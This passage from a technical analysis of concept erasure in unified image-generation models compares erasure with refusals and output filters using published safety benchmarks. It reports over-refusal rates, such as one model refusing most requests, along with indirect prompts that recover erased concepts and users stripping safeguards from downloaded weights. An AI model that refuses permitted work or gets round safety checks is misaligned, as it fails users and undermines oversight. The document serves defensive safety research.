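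A value of 0 means the concept shares none of its territory, and 1 means it shares all of it. The estimates were 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

The argument then has two steps. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the concept after erasure. Let L be the most that this probability can change when an activation moves by one unit. A prompt that used to produce a horse with near certainty must now do so with probability ε or less, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Because a share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, their activations move too. The average movement γ for other concepts is then at least

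$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

With the same ε and L, the minimum for dogs is 3.3 times the minimum for castles. Stronger erasure means a smaller ε, which raises the minimum for every concept with some overlap.

The second step is weaker because the proof needs a further regularity assumption to connect κ, which is a share of the horse region, with γ, which is an average over prompts for everything else. The theorem is best treated as a reason to expect a trade-off, not as a way to calculate its size for a particular edit.

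The experiments show a trade-off between removing the named concept and preserving its neighbors. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, and none averaged both above 90% on removal and above 80% on preservation. The table includes five of these methods. The indirect prompts mention the concept's typical surroundings, such as a jockey or a racetrack, but not the concept itself.

| Method | Removed when named | Still drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbors preserved |
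|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO train models to resist prompts that bring the concept back. STEREO almost stopped indirect recovery but destroyed most neighboring concepts. SLD leaked less than STEREO and preserved far more of them, and UCE beat SEOT on both measures, so a developer can still gain a lot by choosing a better method.

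The benchmark's definition of a neighbor makes the damage look worse than it is. The neighbors of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. A model that has forgotten dogs should stop drawing labradors, but the benchmark counts this as damage. Amara and colleagues instead treat kittens as part of what erasing "cat" should remove. The overlap has the same problem, because mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 for horses. Donkeys are a fairer example. After ESD erased horses, the model still drew donkeys, but it also drew horses for prompts about jockeys. STEREO stopped the model from drawing horses but also ruined its drawings of donkeys.

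All the targets were objects such as animals, cars and trees, and every model was a diffusion model. Nobody knows the overlap for a logo in Liquid. A broad erasure of Coca-Cola would probably put plain red cans and other brands with white script at the greatest risk.

### Erasing over the model's own rewrites

A more targeted option is to train on the descriptions that the model itself would write:

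1. The frozen original model writes several plans for each request in Q_c, the collection of requests that could produce the concept.
2. It draws a picture from each plan, and a detector checks the picture for the concept.
3. The student trains on the plans that produced the concept, while similar plans that produced something harmless go into the set to preserve.

In symbols, with x* as the original model's picture and D_c as the detector's verdict (1 if it finds the concept, 0 if not), the loss is

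$$L=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p^*(\cdot\mid q)}\big[D_c(x^*)\,L_{\text{erase}}(q,r)\big].$$

This concentrates training on the plans that matter in the formula for G(q), with the most weight on those the model writes most often. In BAGEL, a developer could train only the generation expert this way, which would keep the guarantee for plain questions about photographs. *EAR* already filters prompts with a detector, but those prompts come from external language models. Neither *EAR* nor Obliviate trains on a unified model's own plans, so the benefit is untested.

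The original model must generate many text and image examples before training starts, which adds considerable computation, and rare plans may never appear among them. If someone later fine-tunes the model to reason differently, as UniReason's second stage did, it may also start to describe the concept in ways that the erasure never covered. Some plans for Coca-Cola will read much like plans for any red can, so the trade-off with similar concepts remains.

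### Removing text knowledge as well

The most drastic remedy is to make the model forget how to describe the concept's appearance. It could then no longer write a description that lets it generate the concept again. This might suit a private person's face, but for nudity or a logo it would remove knowledge that the developer meant to keep.

It is also hard to remove knowledge of a concept without damaging related knowledge. In UNLINK-VL, the method that reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the targets from 85.1% to 49.8% also reduced its accuracy on related entities, which should have been preserved, from 82.3% to 67.4%. The gentlest method kept accuracy on related entities at 77.1% but left accuracy on the targets at 68.5%. Rewording the questions improved the models' recall. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* reports 55.6% accuracy on paraphrased questions after the strongest text-only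 training. Accuracy on questions that combine two linked facts fell only from 69.7% to 53.1%. A model that can still combine facts might also piece together a description of an erased concept.

Balaji and colleagues developed CrossInf to make forgetting spread further. It estimates which parts of the language model most strongly connect training in one modality to behavior in the other, and trains only those. With LLaVA, it reduced the success rate of harmful text requests after image training from 13.9% to 1.4%, according to the safety classifier. In a unified model, the developer wants forgetting to spread from one wording to another but not into recognition. CrossInf could spread it to both, because the parts that connect words to images are likely to matter for recognition too.

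In BAGEL, removing text knowledge would mean editing the understanding expert, so the guarantee for recognition would no longer hold. It also might not stop the model from drawing the concept, since Aerni and colleagues found that Janus-Pro could draw people it couldn't describe. Nor would it do anything about descriptions that users write themselves.

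## Choosing between erasure, refusals and output checks

A model that no longer draws a concept by name may still draw it from a user's description, so few developers will want to rely on erasure alone. Software around the model can also refuse a request, block a prompt or an uploaded picture, or withhold the finished picture. These checks can make distinctions that erasure can't, such as allowing the Coca-Cola logo in a news illustration but blocking it on a counterfeit label. The developer could also change that rule without retraining anything.

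### The layers around a hosted model

OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation gives an idea of the drawbacks of refusals. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards.

| Safeguards in use | No violating output | No refusal of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on prompts and outputs | 95.5% | 94.1% |
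| The same blocks, plus refusals by the chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |

Letting the chat model refuse reduced violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Both rates come from adversarial conversations, so they don't predict ordinary use. Refusals also depend heavily on wording, as the coded expression for feet showed. At launch, OpenAI's head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas toward preventing real-world harm.

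OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. Classifiers examine the prompt before generation starts. A "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to apply content policies, then examines any input images and, at the end, the finished picture. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses language models to check prompts and also analyzes input images together with the prompt. The combined analysis matters because a harmless photograph and a harmless editing instruction can together produce a harmful picture.

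Neither card mentions concept erasure, so it's unclear whether OpenAI uses it. The 2.5 card does describe filtering explicit material out of the training data. This also affects what the weights contain, but it isn't erasure, because it happens before training.

The published test results can't answer the question either. The system around one of the two 2.5 models blocked 89.1% of prompts designed to produce sexual images, generated a safe picture for 10.4% and showed a violating picture for 0.52%. Outsiders can't see what the model would have drawn for the blocked prompts.

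### How much the checks catch

The 2.0 card reports how well each check worked on pictures generated from adversarial prompts. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In thinking mode, the model reasons and can search the web before generating a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
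| Violating pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating pictures caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating pictures caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two checks complement each other well. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the picture check missed. Both checks missed the other 27, compared with about 20 expected if they had failed independently. In thinking mode, both missed 58, compared with 56 expected.

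OpenAI attributes the low rate of violations in thinking mode to training that teaches the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. This is direct evidence that planning can make pictures safer when the developer trains for it. However, the benefit almost disappears in the last row. If v is the share of pictures that violate the policy and m is the share of those that both checks miss, the share of violating pictures that get through is

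$$u=v\,m.$$

Thinking mode cut the rate of outputs containing the unwanted concept by 70%, but the output check missed roughly three times as large a share of them, so the rate that got through stayed about the same. The model had probably avoided the obvious cases itself, so the remaining ones were harder for the check to catch.

Erasure could have the same effect. It would reduce v, but the remaining pictures of the concept would tend to come from unusual descriptions, which a prompt check is also more likely to miss. Nobody appears to have measured this on an erased model. A developer who combines erasure with checks should therefore measure m again after the edit, because the old value may be far too optimistic.

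### Letting the model inspect its own pictures

A unified model that can still recognize an erased concept can serve as an additional output check. After the model generates a picture, the software uploads it in a new conversation and asks whether it shows a Coca-Cola logo. If the model answers yes, the software withholds the picture from the user. This check doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, so it can catch a logo that was described rather than named. With BAGEL, the software should encode the picture through SigLIP2 alone, so that only the unedited understanding expert produces the answer.

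When a model checks its own images, the generator and the checker may share blind spots. In a hypothetical example, a model draws a logo for 20% of a set of requests and fails to detect it in 5% of those images, so the logo reaches users in 1% of cases. If erasure reduces generation to 2% but damages recognition so that the model misses 60% of the remaining logos, the logo reaches users in 1.2% of cases, slightly more than before. An edit that makes generation ten times rarer helps only if the miss rate rises less than tenfold.

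Even without erasure, a model can miss harmful content in its own images. For example, if its training captions never identified a certain gesture as hateful, it might draw the gesture from a physical description and then fail to flag it.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked unified models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared the answers with outside judges' verdicts in *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark. The leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time, a poor result for a yes-or-no question. The judges found 66.8% of BAGEL's text-to-image outputs unsafe, so BAGEL could have agreed with them two thirds of the time on that task by calling every output unsafe. GPT-5 produced the fewest unsafe outputs but also scored low at judging its own outputs. Checking for a particular logo would probably be easier than answering these broad questions about safety.

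A separate model is a safer choice for the main output check than the erased model itself, particularly if it comes from a different developer and was trained on different data. The model's original weights, from before the erasure, can also run the check if the developer still has them. They avoid any damage from the edit but still have any blind spots the model already had.

The developer also has to decide whether the checker should see the request. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers. On edited pictures, the judge and reviewers agreed 93.0% of the time when the judgment took the purpose of the request into account, and 79.9% when it relied on the picture alone. A request to make someone look injured may change only a few details, which are easy to miss without knowing the request. A logo checker can work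 without the request because the logo is visible in the picture, and leaving the request out prevents users from misleading the checker through it.

### Are image outputs less safe than text outputs?

UniSAFE contains 6,802 test items. Lee and colleagues began with descriptions of unsafe outcomes, such as a picture of one person threatening another with a knife. They turned each of 781 descriptions into four image tasks: generating a picture from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing a picture over four turns. They turned each of another 1,226 into three tasks with text answers. For the more complex tasks, they tried to make each input look harmless on its own.

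The evaluation covered 15 models, counting Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL separately. The table shows, for six of them, the share of outputs that three AI judges considered unsafe. Each model's average covers the tasks it supports.

| Model | Picture from text | Average, image tasks | Text from text | Average, text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 30.4% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 48.3% | 36.4% | 33.0% |
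| BAGEL | 66.8% | 60.7% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 64.1% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 32.6% | 43.1% | 42.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that image outputs are consistently less safe, but the averages show the opposite for OmniGen2, Nexus-GEN and UniWorld-V1. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often misunderstand complex editing instructions and produce arbitrary pictures, which happen to be harmless. Better models don't have this accidental protection. GPT-5's unsafe rate rose from 26.4% when generating pictures from text to 34.8% when combining two pictures.

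Comparisons between images and text are weaker than those within each group, because the two groups start from different unsafe outcomes. The Gemini row also combines two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

The judges are another problem. They were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and all three belong to model families that the benchmark tests. Human reviewers also rated a sample of outputs on a scale from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a high risk. Here are the average ratings from that comparison:

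| Model | Images, people | Text, people | Images, AI judges | Text, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.67 |

The judges rated images almost as people did but were more lenient toward text, which exaggerated the difference between images and text. In the human reviewers' ratings, that difference is clear for GPT-5, small for Gemini and absent for the Qwen models. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.962 between the judges and the reviewers, but a high correlation doesn't rule out this bias.

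Uni-SafeBench, which Peng and colleagues introduced in April 2026, reaches the opposite result for BAGEL. The benchmark has 2,939 malicious requests across seven tasks. Its judge, which uses Qwen3-VL-8B, rated 46.3% of BAGEL's answers to harmful text requests unsafe, but only 20.7% of its pictures. With a much larger Qwen model as the judge, the rates were 49.0% and 39.9%. The larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate, since the smaller one had agreed with people on 92.3% of a sample of generated pictures.

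These results are evidence of a gap between images and text for GPT-5, but not of a general rule. A developer should measure image and text outputs separately and have people check some of each.

### Are unified models less safe than specialized ones?

Uni-SafeBench covers 16 models: two language models, three vision-language models and 11 unified models. It counts an output as safe only if the output is harmless both on its own and in light of the request. Overall, Qwen2.5-VL was safe 92.6% of the time, Janus-Pro 57.5% and BAGEL 53.1%. But these models support different tasks, so it is fairer to compare them on one that they share. This table shows how often they responded safely to harmful requests for text:

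| Model | Language model it started from | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 64.8% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 63.5% |

The models built from Qwen lost some of its safety training. On 630 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5 assigned an average combined probability of 94.2% to words that begin a refusal. BAGEL, one of the models built from it, assigned them about 0.002%. Developers who turn a safety-trained language model into a unified one can't assume that it will still refuse harmful requests.

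Much of Janus-Pro's weakness, by contrast, seems to come from missing safety training, which a developer could add, rather than from unification. Peng and colleagues find a large drop in safety from DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which had safety training, to Janus-Pro. But Janus-Pro was only 1.3 points less safe on this task than DeepSeek-VL-Base, which had no safety training. On the four tasks that involve questions about images, it was 1 to 15 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Base.

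Peng and colleagues also conclude that open unified models are less safe than specialized image generators, but they didn't test any specialized generators. The UniSAFE results give some reason to doubt the claim. Qwen-Image, which generates images with a separate diffusion transformer, had the highest unsafe rate in text-to-image generation, at 73.1%.

High safety scores can also be misleading. Chameleon was safe 99.3% of the time in Uni-SafeBench, but it refused 82.7% of requests and answered only 24.5% of ordinary questions about images correctly. Neither benchmark measures wrongful refusals or tests an erased model. Both compare commercial services that include filters with open models run without them, so the large gap between the two groups may reflect the filters as well as the weights.

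### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A company that hosts its model handles every request, so it can change filters and watch for repeated misuse while keeping the weights private. OpenAI, for example, suspends some accounts when it detects repeated biological misuse. For a concept that a hosted model must still recognize, checks are usually the better first choice because they leave the weights unchanged. Erasure is worth adding if the failures that checks miss are serious enough to justify some damage to similar concepts.

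If users can download the weights, they can remove any check that runs outside the model and any separately supplied adapter, leaving only the safeguards built into the weights. A developer can filter the training data for a new model, but for a finished one, erasure is far cheaper than retraining. Further training can restore erased concepts, although Leghettas and Püschel cite defenses designed to resist this. Erasure in a released model is therefore best seen as protection against casual use, and the developer shouldn't promise more.

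Some harmful pictures are poor targets for erasure in either setting. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce infographics about dangerous biological substances, an expert found that a few were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI responded with a special policy for its input and output checks. Such pictures have no fixed appearance, and their danger comes largely from the written information they contain, so erasing a visual concept wouldn't address that danger.

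An output check can detect a private person's face only if some system keeps reference images of her, which she may object to. Erasing the model's ability to both generate and recognize her face avoids this, but the developer then needs a way to test the erasure without keeping her photographs longer than necessary.

The table applies these considerations to the main types of concept. Its recommendations are judgments based on the available evidence, because no published study compares all of these safeguards on one model.

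| Concept | Must the model still recognize it? | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Yes, for moderation | Check prompts, uploads and finished pictures; add erasure as a further barrier if recognition survives | Filter the training data if possible; otherwise erase, merge the edit and test recognition before release |
| A brand's logo | Yes, for product search and image descriptions | Check finished pictures with a separate detector; erase if too many logos still get through | Erase under several wordings; edit only generation weights where the design allows it |
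| A private person's face | Probably not | Erase generation and recognition; use face matching only if she agrees to it | Erase both before release, since later copies are beyond the developer's control |
| Harm that depends on context, such as a faked news photograph | Yes | Check the request and the picture together; erasure is a poor fit | No strong option; train the model to refuse, and consider not releasing the weights if the risk is severe |
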